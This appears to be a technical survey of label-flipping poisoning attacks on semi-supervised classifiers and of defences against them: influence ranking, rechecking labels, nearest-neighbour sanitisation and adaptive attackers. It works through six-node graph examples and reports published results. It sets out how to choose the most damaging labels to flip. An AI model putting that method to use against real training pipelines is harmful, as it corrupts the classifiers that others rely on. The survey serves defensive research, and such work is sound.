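# Defences against label poisoning in semi-supervised learning

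## Semi-supervised learning, poisoned labels and how a defence is tested

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and a large set of unlabelled ones. It is useful because labels are usually harder to get than data. A web crawler can collect millions of images, but a person has to label each one, and in some fields labelling is much slower. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) gives the example of protein shapes, where expert crystallographers need months of analysis to label one example. Unlabelled examples help because similar examples tend to belong to the same class, so a label on one is evidence about the others.

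Semi-supervised learning is vulnerable to wrong labels because one known label can decide many predictions. In label poisoning, or label flipping, an attacker changes some training labels before training so that the learner makes errors. *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) lists several ways poisoned labels can enter the training data: through crowd workers, through data scraped from the internet without much quality control, and through federated learning, where many parties train a shared model and any of them may submit bad labels. The paper also points out that a wrong label is harder to notice on a graph node than on a photograph, which anyone can check by looking.

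How far a bad label spreads depends on how the learner uses the unlabelled data. Researchers have built defences for label propagation on a similarity graph, graph neural networks, and networks that train on their own predictions.

### Label propagation

Label propagation starts by building a graph in which each example is a node. The edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$ that is large when the two examples are alike. A common choice is $w_{ij} = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2)$, where $x_i$ holds the features of example $i$ and $\gamma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

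The algorithm then looks for a score $f_i$ at every node. At labelled nodes the score must equal the given label. Zhu and colleagues use the labels 0 and 1; Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, use $-1$ and $+1$, which is handier, because the sign of the score then gives the predicted class. At the unlabelled nodes the scores are whatever minimises the energy

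$$E(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2 .$$

A term in this sum is large when two strongly tied nodes have different scores. The minimum is therefore the smoothest set of scores that still agrees with every given label. Setting the derivative with respect to one unlabelled score $f_j$ to zero gives

$$f_j = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij} f_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}} ,$$

so each unlabelled node has the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. Some of those neighbours are themselves unlabelled, and the equations have to hold all at once. To solve them, split the weight matrix $W$ into blocks for labelled nodes ($L$) and unlabelled nodes ($U$), and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with each node's total edge weight. Then

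$$f_U = (D_{UU} - W_{UU})^{-1} W_{UL}\, y_L = K\, y_L ,$$

where $y_L$ is the list of given labels. Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, describe an equivalent procedure that avoids the matrix inverse: average every node over its neighbours, reset the labelled nodes to their given labels, and repeat until the scores settle. The usual name for the resetting is clamping.

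The matrix $K$ depends only on the graph. Each row corresponds to an unlabelled node and contains a non-negative share for every labelled node, with the shares adding up to one. Zhu and colleagues interpret these shares using a random walk, in which a particle starts at the unlabelled node and moves along edges at random, choosing heavier edges more often, until it reaches a labelled node. Each labelled node's share is the probability that the walk ends there. Because the scores are linear in the labels, an attacker who has the graph can compute the effect of flipping a label before doing it.

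A graph of six nodes is small enough to work by hand. Labelled node $a$ is positive, and labelled nodes $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are negative. Unlabelled node $u$, whose true class is positive, has an edge of weight 1 to $a$ and an edge of weight 0.1 to $b_1$. Unlabelled node $v$, whose true class is negative, has edges of weight 1 to $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. There are no other edges. Since $u$ and $v$ do not touch, each score is a plain average over labelled neighbours:

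$$f_u = \frac{1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1)}{1.1} = \frac{0.9}{1.1} \approx 0.82, \qquad f_v = \frac{(-1) + (-1) + (-1)}{3} = -1 .$$

Both predictions are right, but the score of $u$ depends almost entirely on one label, even though 0.82 looks fairly safe. A walk from $u$ ends at $a$ ten times out of eleven. The score of $v$ draws a third of its weight from each of three labels.

Clamping makes sense only if the given labels are correct, and Zhu and colleagues state this assumption. They also briefly mention how one could loosen the clamp if there were reason to doubt the labels, as there is when labels are poisoned.

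### Graph neural networks and pseudo-labels

In many datasets the graph comes ready-made: papers cite papers, customers buy products together. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies the nodes of such a graph by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The most common design in the work on label poisoning is Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN). Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, write one of its layers as

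$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \mathrm{Mean}\{h_j^{(l-1)} : j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}\}\right).$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is the node's own feature list, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights (unrelated to the edge weights above), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With two layers, a node's representation depends on everything within two steps of it. A last step turns that representation into a probability for each class, and training adjusts the weights so that the labelled nodes get high probabilities for their given labels.

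Unlike label propagation, the network uses labels only in its training loss. It does not take them as inputs, and its output at a labelled node is not clamped to the label. A bad label shifts weights that all nodes share, so it can change predictions in parts of the graph that have no close tie to the poisoned node. However, the network's prediction for a training node can in principle differ from that node's label, which is impossible in clamped label propagation.

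Label propagation and GNNs both rely on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to belong to the same class. In the six-node graph, four of the five edges join nodes of the same class; the exception is the weak edge between $u$ and $b_1$. Bissessur and colleagues list homophily values for the standard test graphs, on a scale where 1 means that every edge joins nodes of the same class. Cora ML, a citation graph with 2,810 nodes in seven classes, has a value of 0.81, PubMed has 0.80 and Citeseer 0.74. Actor, whose edges record which actors appear together, has 0.22. Where homophily is that low, a neighbour's label is poor evidence of a node's class, both for a classifier and for any defence that checks a label against those of neighbouring nodes.

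Pseudo-labelling needs no graph. The model predicts a label for an unlabelled example, then trains on that pseudo-label as if a person had supplied it. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, describes the procedure that the leading image classifiers of the time shared. The current model predicts a label for each unlabelled image, the images and their predicted labels join the training set, and supervised training on the enlarged set produces the next version of the model. The methods differ in how they handle low-confidence predictions. UDA, for example, treats an image as labelled only once the model's confidence in its prediction passes 0.95. Early in training, only images close to a labelled one reach that threshold. Once they join the training set, images close to them reach it too, so labels spread through the data much as they do on a similarity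 graph.

Carlini reports that FixMatch has an error of 5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, while none of the older techniques got below 45%. But a model trained this way learns from its own guesses, so a wrong guess in one round becomes training data in the next. An attacker can therefore leave every label alone and plant unlabelled examples that lead the model into wrong guesses, which the graph methods do not allow in the same form.

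### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

A threat model specifies the attacker's knowledge, powers, budget and goal. Two papers may both report robustness to label poisoning but differ on all four, in which case their results are not comparable.

Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In their main experiments, Lingam and colleagues assume the attacker knows the graph, the features and every true label, including those of the test nodes. Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but they defend the assumption as a worst case that shows how fragile the model itself is. Franci and colleagues assume a less informed attacker, who sees the inputs and the given labels but does not know which learning algorithm will use them.

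Secrecy turns out to protect rather little, at least for label propagation. Liu and colleagues compared an attacker who knew the true classes of the unlabelled examples with one who had to make do with the model's own predictions. On two classification datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of text (rcv1), both attackers picked exactly the same labels to flip, apart from the single-flip case on the text data. An attacker with a poor idea of the graph did almost as well too. On a regression dataset, guessing the kernel parameter $\gamma$ at an eighth of its real value lowered the prediction error that the attack caused from 0.223 to 0.218. (Guessing too high hurt the attack more, since the attacker's graph then falls apart into isolated nodes.)

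In most work on label poisoning, the attacker can change only the given labels, not the features or edges. Carlini's attacker controls no labels and instead adds unlabelled examples by uploading material to the internet in the hope that a scraper will collect it.

The budget is the number or share of labels or unlabelled examples that the attacker may change or add. Lingam and colleagues write it as a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labelled nodes. With the usual 140 training labels on Cora ML, a 5% budget allows seven flips and a 30% budget allows 42. They think smaller budgets are more likely in practice. There are about 180 billion ways to choose which seven labels to flip, even before choosing their new classes, so an attacker cannot try them all. Carlini caps the planted examples at 1% of the unlabelled set.

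The same budget of flipped labels can do much more damage on one dataset than on another. With 1,000 labels, Liu and colleagues needed about five flips to raise label propagation's error to near 50% on the digits, and about 30 on the text data. They also found that models with more labelled examples held up better, which is consistent with the six-node graph, where the node with three equally weighted labelled neighbours is better supported.

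Finally, attackers differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attacker wants as many errors as possible, wherever they fall, while a targeted attacker wants one particular example to get one particular wrong label. An attacker who only wants to turn $u$ negative is targeted, and can succeed even if the accuracy over all nodes barely changes. Average accuracy, which most papers report, is therefore the wrong measure for a defence against targeted attacks.

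A test must also specify what the defender knows and can do. In Lingam and colleagues' version, the defender knows that some labels may be bad but not which ones. The defender tunes the model's settings on held-out labels from the same possibly poisoned pool, then trains from scratch. The source of the held-out labels matters because a defender with a supply of labels known to be clean could train on those alone. A fair test also reports accuracy on correctly labelled test examples, both after training on poisoned labels and after training on clean labels. The second figure shows how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

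### Random flips, transfer attacks and adaptive attacks

Label noise means wrong labels that arise by accident. Researchers usually model it as random flips, in which each label changes with some fixed probability, either to any other class or always to one particular class. Methods from the large literature on noisy labels may not defend against poisoning, because random flips test the average case and an attacker looks for the worst case.

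The six-node graph has four labels. Flipping $a$ causes an error, but flipping $b_1$, $b_2$ or $b_3$ leaves both predictions correct. A single random flip therefore does damage one time in four, while an attacker who can choose will always flip $a$. In real graphs, too, some flips do more damage than others. Lingam and colleagues tried every possible flip on a tiny version of Cora ML and found that the single most damaging one cut a GCN's test accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%. Liu and colleagues found that random flips hardly lowered the accuracy of label propagation on their digit and text data, although two or three chosen flips could reduce it to the level of guessing on the digits.

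Another reason a method may cope with noise but fail against poisoning is that an attacker can flip several neighbouring labels. Random errors don't depend on the graph, so a wrong label usually sits among correct ones, and a method can rely on that majority. The share of wrong labels can be the same in both cases, so a claim such as "robust to 20% wrong labels" means little without knowing whether the errors were random or chosen by an attacker. Tests that use random flips also differ in severity. Lingam and colleagues prove that, for a given flip rate, random flips do the most harm to an ideal classifier when each class can change into only one other class.

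Chosen flips are better evidence, but it matters what the attacker chose them against. The attacker's full problem has two levels. For a candidate set of poisoned labels $H$, the defender trains a model; the attacker wants the $H$ whose trained model does worst on the test nodes:

$$\max_{H}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big(\theta^*(H)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(H) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta; H),$$

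with at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of labelled nodes changed in $H$. Solving this exactly is out of reach in general, because every candidate calls for a fresh training run. Most attacks therefore replace the real model with a simpler stand-in. Lingam and colleagues, for example, strip the GCN of its non-linear steps and fit what remains by least squares. The trained weights then have a closed form, the predictions become linear in the labels, as in label propagation, and a standard linear programme finds the best flips for the stand-in. They then use those flips to poison the real network. An attack that somebody computes against one model and uses against another is a transfer attack. An adaptive attack is one that its designer builds with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat.

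Suppose a defence filters out suspicious labels before training. A transfer attack computed on an undefended model does not account for this and may use its whole budget on flips that the filter removes, so the defended model scores well. An attacker who knew about the filter would choose only flips that pass it, and might find some that also cause it to remove clean labels. Accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack, and can be far above it when the attack ignores the defence.

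Work on another kind of attack on graphs suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 works that proposed a robust GNN and found almost no tests with adaptive attacks. It then tested seven of the defences with custom attacks. All seven were less robust than originally reported, and some did worse than an undefended GCN. Those attacks changed edges, so the result does not carry over directly to changed labels, but it shows how misleading non-adaptive tests can be across a whole literature. Most tests of label-poisoning defences have the same gap. Even Bissessur and colleagues, in the newest of these works, use attacks computed on linear or kernel stand-ins.

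An adaptive attack is not necessarily a strong one, though. Lingam and colleagues also built attacks that follow the actual target network through its training steps and adjust the poisoned labels accordingly. On average these did worse than the attacks on the linear stand-in, which were solved exactly, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. A defence that survives an adaptive attack may therefore have faced only a weak one, so a careful evaluation also runs strong transfer attacks.

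A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated budget. It gives a lower bound on a model's robustness, whereas testing the model against specific attacks gives only an upper bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

The defences intervene at different points. Franci and colleagues recheck the most influential labels before label propagation runs. A nearest-neighbour filter replaces labels that disagree with those around them. Soft clamping lets label propagation depart from a given label, with a penalty. For GNNs, Zhang and colleagues use communities in the graph as a second source of supervision, and Bissessur and colleagues deliberately flip labels as the network learns. Several other GNN methods, built for accidental noise, reweight or correct labels during training.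 Carlini filters planted examples out of the unlabelled data. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), Sabanayagam and colleagues compute certificates, which are proofs of robustness, for networks with very wide layers. Other schemes provide proofs by training many models on separate parts of the labels and taking a vote on every prediction.

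## Rechecking the most influential labels before label propagation

Rechecking every label costs about as much as labelling from scratch, but a defender can afford to recheck a few. This is worth doing if a few labels account for most of the damage an attacker could do. In label propagation, the defender can tell whether they do from the graph alone, because the predictions are the given labels multiplied by a matrix fixed by the graph, $f_U = K y_L$.

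### How far one label reaches

For the six-node graph, with rows for $u$ and $v$ and columns for $a$, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, the matrix is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 10/11 & 1/11 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column shows how much one label contributes to the predictions. The column for $a$ adds up to 0.91, the column for $b_1$ to 0.42, and the columns for $b_2$ and $b_3$ to 0.33 each. Since every row adds up to one, the column sums add up to the number of unlabelled nodes. The average label therefore accounts for that number of predictions divided by the number of labelled nodes. The digit data that Liu and colleagues used contain 26,014 images, so with 50 labelled, the average label accounts for about 519 predictions.

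Flipping label $i$ moves the score at node $j$ by $2K_{ji}$, because the label's contribution changes sign. If the flipped labels all supported the prediction at $j$, the prediction changes once their shares in row $j$ total more than $|f_j|/2$. For $u$, whose score is 0.82, that threshold is 0.41. Label $a$ has a share of 0.91, so flipping it moves the score to $-1$ and makes the prediction wrong. The threshold for $v$ is 0.5, and each of its three labels has a share of one third. Flipping one raises the score from $-1$ to $-0.33$, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Flipping two raises the score to 0.33 and makes the prediction wrong.

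An attacker who cares about a single node has an easy job. They sort the labels that support the current prediction by their share in that node's row, and flip from the top until the total passes the threshold. No other choice needs fewer flips. Things get harder when the attacker wants as many errors as possible, since a flip that ruins one prediction may do nothing for another, or even help it. (Flipping $b_1$ pushes the score of $u$ from 0.82 up to 1.)

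### The search for the worst flips

Liu and colleagues worked out attacks for regression, where the labels are numbers, and for classification with two classes.

In regression the attacker may change every label a little, and a budget $d$ limits the overall size of the change, so $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le d$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes. The predictions then move by $K\delta$. An attacker who does not know the true values can try to move the predictions as far as possible by setting $\delta$ to $d$ times the top right singular vector of $K$, which is the direction that $K$ stretches most. On the six-node graph this vector is roughly $(0.99, 0.12, 0.02, 0.02)$, so nearly all of the change falls on $a$. An attacker who knows the true values can do slightly better by increasing the errors that the predictions already have. That makes the problem non-convex, but Liu and colleagues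 prove that a simple gradient method still finds the best solution, except in a degenerate case.

The regression experiments used two datasets, cadata (8,000 examples with 8 features) and E2006 (19,227 examples with about 150,000 features). On cadata, a change of magnitude 3 to a label vector of magnitude 37 raised the typical prediction error from 0.2 to 0.3, where the true values run from 0 to 1. In tests that capped the number of labels the attacker could change, the error rose steeply over the first few labels and then levelled off. Most of the damage therefore came from a small part of the labels, which is encouraging for a defender who can check only a small part.

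In classification with labels $-1$ and $+1$, the attacker can only flip a label or leave it unchanged. The attacker chooses at most $c_{\max}$ labels to flip so that the sign of $K y_L$ is wrong at as many nodes as possible. This integer problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

A greedy search is the obvious shortcut, but it can go wrong. It flips whichever label adds the most errors, keeps it flipped, and repeats until the budget runs out. In the six-node graph, it first flips $a$, which adds an error at $u$. After that, no single flip adds an error, because $v$ stays negative when only one of its labels changes. Flipping two labels together would make $v$ positive, but the search misses this because it tests one flip at a time.

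Liu and colleagues therefore propose a probabilistic solver. It gives each label a probability of being flipped and adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient steps to raise the expected damage, with a penalty that keeps the probabilities small. To make gradients possible, the solver replaces the sign function with the smooth function tanh, and the random choice of whether to flip each label with a smooth random variable. Replacing the sign function matters most in the example, because a flip that moves $v$ halfway to zero now counts as some damage. At the end, the solver flips the $c_{\max}$ labels with the highest probabilities. On the text dataset rcv1, with 1,000 labels and up to 29 flips, the greedy search did about as well as the probabilistic solver for small budgets but worse for larger ones. A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper pointed out that the classification attack,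 unlike the regression attack, has no theory behind it, so there may be better flips that neither solver finds.

Even the greedy search reduced label propagation to guessing on handwritten ones and sevens from the MNIST collection. Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that this took two flips among 50 labels, but in their experiments section they report three, with accuracy falling from 98.46% to 50%. Either way, the attacker needs to reach very few people or files.

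Liu and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of picking which labels to flip, choosing the nodes with the largest total edge weight or the highest PageRank (a score that is high for nodes with many well-connected neighbours). Both did much worse, and neither lowered accuracy much. The six-node graph suggests why. The labelled node with the largest total edge weight is $b_1$, at 1.1 against 1 for the others, but flipping it causes no errors. Flipping $a$ does more damage because $u$ depends almost entirely on $a$ for its label. In this graph, a defender who rechecked the best-connected nodes first would start with $b_1$ instead of $a$.

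The same approach works on other learners whose predictions are linear in the labels. Liu and colleagues extend it to manifold regularisation, which fits an ordinary model with an added penalty for giving similar examples different outputs. With a linear model, the fitted weights are again a fixed matrix times the labels. On cadata, the attack harmed predictions on new examples about as much as on the unlabelled examples used in training. *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* uses a similar link between labels and predictions to attack graph convolutional networks.

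Extra labels made the models more resistant on all four datasets, as expected when more labels share each row of $K$, but resistance grew more slowly than the number of labels. Going from 50 labels to 1,000 raised the number of flips needed on the digits from two or three to about five, which lowered the share of labels an attacker must flip from at least 4% to about 0.5%. The larger set is therefore harder to poison for an attacker who has to bribe each annotator separately, but easier for one who controls a fixed share of the annotators.

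### Ranking labels by direct influence

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, but the meta-reviewer objected that it proposed no counter-measures. Franci and colleagues later proposed one, although most of their paper is about a new attack. Both the attack and the defence rely on ranking the labels by influence.

Their score, the Major Influence Range (MIR), quickly approximates the result of label propagation. It uses direct influence, which is how strongly a labelled input affects unlabelled inputs through its own similarity to them, to find the labels that would spoil the most predictions if flipped. The attacker ranks the labels by this score and flips the highest-ranked first. In the six-node graph the approximation loses no accuracy, because $u$ and $v$ are not connected and every random walk ends after one step. In a larger graph, many walks pass through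 other unlabelled nodes before they reach a label, and a label's effect through those walks is harder to estimate from direct influence.

Franci and colleagues measured the correlation between the score and the error that label propagation makes after the flips. It ranged from about 0.3 to 0.99, depending on the setting. The ranking is nearly as good as running the attack when the correlation is near 0.99, but only a rough guide when it is near 0.3. Defenders should therefore check the correlation on their own data before using the list. This check requires only some trial flips and the model's own predictions.

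The evaluation uses MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and RCV1 news texts, each reduced to two classes and tested in 24 settings. The settings vary the share of inputs that have labels (5%, 15% or 25%), the share of those labels that the attacker flips (5% to 20%), and whether learning is transductive or inductive. In transductive learning, label propagation only labels the unlabelled inputs in the graph. In inductive learning, a second model, either a random forest or a small neural network, then classifies new inputs.

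In the transductive tests, flipping labels by influence raised the error more than either of Liu and colleagues' solvers at every budget on every dataset. With 15% of the inputs labelled and a tenth of those labels flipped, it raised the error on MNIST from 0.69% to 27.5%, compared with 9.8% for the probabilistic solver and 1.3% for the greedy one. On RCV1 the gap was small, with errors of 31.3%, 28.0% and 27.1% respectively. A rough influence score can beat methods that use $K$ itself if those methods search poorly. The greedy search caused an error of exactly 1.27% on MNIST whether it flipped 5% of the labels or 20%, which strongly suggests that it got stuck.

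The influence ranking did not always cause the most error. On RCV1, with 5% of the inputs labelled, 10% of the labels flipped and a random forest as the second model, it caused an error of 16.0%, compared with 36.6% for the probabilistic attack.

The paper's statements about speed are inconsistent, so the measured runtimes are a better guide. The influence method took a median of 7.7 seconds to pick 20 labels on MNIST, 6.4 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 55 seconds on RCV1. It was 2 to 4 times faster than the probabilistic solver and 11 to 74 times faster than the greedy one. The comparison hardly matters to the defender, because the influence method computes the list in under a minute, far less time than a person needs to check it.

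In these results, having more labels did not protect label propagation on MNIST or RCV1 when the attacker flipped a fixed share of them. With a tenth of the labels flipped, the error on MNIST was 27.1%, 27.5% and 29.9% as the labelled share grew from 5% to 25%, and the error on RCV1 also rose. The error fell only on CIFAR-10, from 53.1% to 35.7%. This agrees with the earlier point about annotators.

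The other discrepancy is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues' greedy search ruined label propagation on the digits by flipping about 0.5% of 1,000 labels. Franci and colleagues say they followed the same protocol for reducing the data to two classes, yet greedily flipping 5% of the labels left their error on MNIST at 3% or less, and even their own attack raised it to only 16 to 17%. The most likely cause is the graph, since $K$ depends on nothing else. In some graphs, nearly all the scores are close to zero, so a few flips can push them all to the same side of it. With two classes of about equal size, that gives an error near 50%. Whatever the cause, the defence was tested on the more robust of the two set-ups, and its results may be worse on a graph like Liu and colleagues'.

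### Checking the top of the list

The defender ranks the labels by influence, has a trusted person check the most influential ones, and replaces any wrong labels that person finds. Label propagation then runs as usual.

Franci and colleagues tested this defence against their own attack, which flipped a tenth of the labels. The defender could recheck a third as many labels as the attacker had flipped, so with 300 labels the attacker would flip 30 and the defender would recheck 10. Alternatively, the defender could use the same effort to label that many new inputs. The table gives the error of label propagation in per cent when 15% of the inputs have labels.

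| Dataset | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, new labels bought | Attack, top labels rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 27.48 | 25.64 | 16.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.52 | 37.98 | 36.35 | 23.17 |
| RCV1 | 8.19 | 31.26 | 29.62 | 19.58 |

Franci and colleagues conclude that rechecking one third of the poisoned labels halves the error rate on average. That average includes the inductive tests, where the defence did better. For label propagation alone, the error fell by an average of 38% over the nine combinations of dataset and labelled share, and for the second model by 62%. The second figure is less certain because the CIFAR-10 errors without a defence differ from those elsewhere in the paper for what should be the same tests. Rechecking removed between 41% and 72% of the error that the attack added, which excludes the mistakes label propagation makes on clean data.

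Adding new labels lowered the error of label propagation by only about 7% on average. A new label takes a small share of each row of $K$, so the flipped labels keep most of theirs. By contrast, rechecking $a$ in the six-node graph corrects a label that holds ten elevenths of the row for $u$. New labels helped more in the inductive tests on MNIST, where they cut the error by about 40%, but rechecking cut it by about 80%.

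These are good results for so little work, but the test favours the defence about as much as a test could. The attacker flipped the top tenth of the ranking and the defender rechecked the top thirtieth of the same ranking, so every label the defender rechecked was poisoned. A real defender also does not know how many labels are poisoned, and so cannot set the number of checks to a third of that number. Franci and colleagues did not try the defence against Liu and colleagues' solvers, even though one of them was more than twice as damaging on RCV1 when a random forest did the final classification. An attack that picks different labels would have fewer of them near the top of the ranking.

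### An attacker who knows the list

The attacker can compute the ranking as easily as the defender can. If they know that the defender will recheck the top-ranked labels, they can flip the ones ranked just below instead. Franci and colleagues did not test such an attacker, so the following argument is untested, but their figures are enough to estimate roughly how much avoiding the rechecked labels would weaken the attack.

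How many labels need rechecking depends on how fast influence falls with rank. On MNIST with 15% of the inputs labelled, flipping the most influential 5% of the labels added 15.4 percentage points to the error, and the next three groups of 5% added 11.4, 9.6 and 8.6 points. The corresponding increases were 13.8, 9.3, 7.6 and 7.4 points on RCV1, and 14.5, 6.0, 7.0 and 6.7 on CIFAR-10. The top group matters most, but the decline is slow. The fourth group still added more than half as much error as the first on MNIST and RCV1, and nearly half as much on CIFAR-10.

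After the defender corrects the top third of the flips, the remaining damage comes entirely from the other two thirds, which all lie below the cut. An attacker who skipped the checked labels could do the same damage with two thirds of the budget and use the rest on the next labels on the list. If the effects of flips roughly add up, the error would be about 22.8% on MNIST, 27.9% on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on RCV1. The error added by the attack would then be about 80%, 50% and 70% of what it would be with no defence, compared with 59%, 28% and 49% when the attacker ignores the check. The defence would still help, but its benefit on MNIST would fall by more than half.

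Adding up the effects of individual flips gives only an approximate total, since two flips together can overturn a prediction that neither would overturn alone. The estimate also assumes that the attacker knows how many labels the defender will check. An attacker who has to guess can start further down the list and make a modest number of extra flips, because influence declines so slowly there.

A defender could make avoiding the checks less rewarding by choosing which labels to recheck at random. Suppose they recheck each label in the top tenth with probability one third, which takes the same number of checks as the fixed list. The attacker can then no longer safely flip the labels just below the fixed list's cutoff. By the same rough addition, their best plan is to flip the top 5%, accepting that some will be caught, and spend the rest of the budget just outside the top tenth. On MNIST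 this gives an error of about 21%, a small improvement on the 22.8% with a fixed list.

Checking also does something that the error rates do not show. Once a trusted person has confirmed a label, the attacker cannot use it, and its share in every row of $K$ is safe. The prediction at node $j$ cannot change, however many of the other labels are wrong, if

$$\Big|\sum_{i \text{ checked}} K_{ji}\, y_i\Big| \;>\; \sum_{i \text{ unchecked}} K_{ji} .$$

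In the six-node graph, checking $a$ makes $u$ permanently safe, because 10/11 is more than 1/11. Protecting $v$ in the same way requires checking two of its three labels, so protecting both nodes takes three checks for four labels, which is hardly a saving. With no checks, an attacker who has two flips can cause one error. If $a$ is checked, an adaptive attacker can flip $b_1$ and $b_2$ instead and still cause one error, at $v$ rather than $u$.

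A defender who wants guarantees of this kind would recheck the labels that make the inequality hold for the most nodes. This would sometimes mean choosing a moderately influential label that completes the protection of many nodes over a more influential one that completes none.

Targeted attacks are a more serious gap. The ranking puts labels with a wide reach first, but an attacker who wants one particular node misclassified may need only a label that affects that node and hardly any other. Such a label can have nearly all the weight in one row of $K$ while its column sums to little more than one. Where the average label accounts for hundreds of predictions, this label would rank near the bottom, and nobody would check it. A defender who knows which predictions matter most can instead rank labels by their shares in those rows, but this helps only if the attacker's target is among those predictions.

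Rechecking helps only if the second opinion is right. If crowd workers supplied the bad labels, the same crowd may give the same answers again, so the defender needs someone independent and competent. Such a person is easy to find for photographs of digits. For the protein shapes in Zhu and colleagues' example, one label takes months of expert work, so even ten checks may be too many. Where no suitable person is available, the defender has to judge the labels from the data, for instance by relabelling an example when enough of its nearest neighbours share a different label, as Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) propose in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*.

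## Filtering labels that disagree with their neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* proposes an automatic filter that compares the given labels with one another and corrects suspicious ones before training, so the defender doesn't need anyone to recheck them.

### How the filter works

The filter has two settings, the number of neighbours $k$ and a threshold $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1. It goes through the labelled examples one at a time.

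1. Find the $k$ other labelled examples whose features are closest, usually by Euclidean distance.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours, and the share of the neighbours that have it.
3. If the share is at least $\eta$, give the example that label. Otherwise keep the label it came with.

The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes.

Paudice and colleagues expect the filter to work because an aggressive attacker prefers to flip labels deep inside a class, where almost every neighbour has the correct label. They consider linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and flips far from that boundary do the most damage. The filter will also change some correct labels where the classes overlap, but they argue that this does little harm because it should happen about equally often in both classes.

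With two classes, the more common label always makes up at least half of the neighbours, so the condition in the third step always holds at $\eta = 0.5$. The filter then replaces every label with the majority label of its neighbours, regardless of the original label. Paudice and colleagues used this setting in their main tests, so their defence there amounts to predicting each label from the others. How well it works depends on how accurate nearest-neighbour prediction is on the data.

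### Tests on fully labelled data

Paudice and colleagues used three two-class datasets in their tests: 569 breast cancer cases, 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST, and 4,100 emails sorted into spam and non-spam. They randomly split each dataset ten times, each time using 100 examples to train a linear classifier, 100 to choose the settings and the rest for testing.

Their attack is a greedy search like Liu and colleagues', except that the attacker has to retrain the classifier for each candidate flip and measure its loss on separate data. Choosing 20 flips out of 100 labels this way takes about 1,800 training runs.

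With 20% of the labels flipped and no filter, the classification error rose to 2.8 times its clean value on the breast cancer data, 6.0 times on the digits and 4.5 times on the emails. With the filter, the error stayed close to its clean value on the breast cancer data and the emails, and was very slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, the filter made the classifier slightly worse.

The best settings depended on how many labels the attacker flipped. On the breast cancer data, a large $k$ worked better against many flips, while a small $k$ was slightly better with few or none. A high threshold left more of the attacker's flips in place, and a low one slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. A defender does not know how many labels are wrong, so Paudice and colleagues chose $k$ using the second set of 100 examples, which they assumed the attacker could not alter.

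That assumption weakens the result, because a defender with as many trusted labels as untrusted ones could train on the trusted ones alone. The paper does not compare the filter with this option, so its tests do not show that the filter helps such a defender. With a much smaller trusted set, training on it alone would be less attractive, but the choice of $k$ would also be less reliable.

The attack is also a transfer attack, computed against an undefended classifier, and it flips the labels that the filter's designers expected to stand out. Paudice and colleagues leave for future work attackers who try to avoid detection or who coordinate their flips.

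These tests used supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. Filtering is harder in semi-supervised learning because the filter has fewer labels to compare and each mistake can affect many more predictions.

### What changes when labels are scarce

In the six-node graph, only $a$, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ have labels. A filter that uses three neighbours therefore compares each labelled node with the other three, however far away they are. The neighbours of $a$ are all negative, so the filter changes $a$'s correct label from positive to negative. Label propagation then gives $u$ a score of $-1$, which is wrong. Raising the threshold does not prevent this, because the neighbours are unanimous. Using one or two neighbours does not prevent it, because every other label is negative.

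If the attacker flips $a$ first, all four labels are negative and the filter finds nothing to correct. The table shows the number of wrong predictions among $u$ and $v$ in each case. The last two columns use thresholds of 0.5, where the filter changes a label on a majority vote, and 1, where it changes a label only on a unanimous vote.

| Labels the defender receives | No filter | Majority filter | Unanimous filter |
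|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of $b_1$, $b_2$, $b_3$ flipped | 0 | 2 | 0 |

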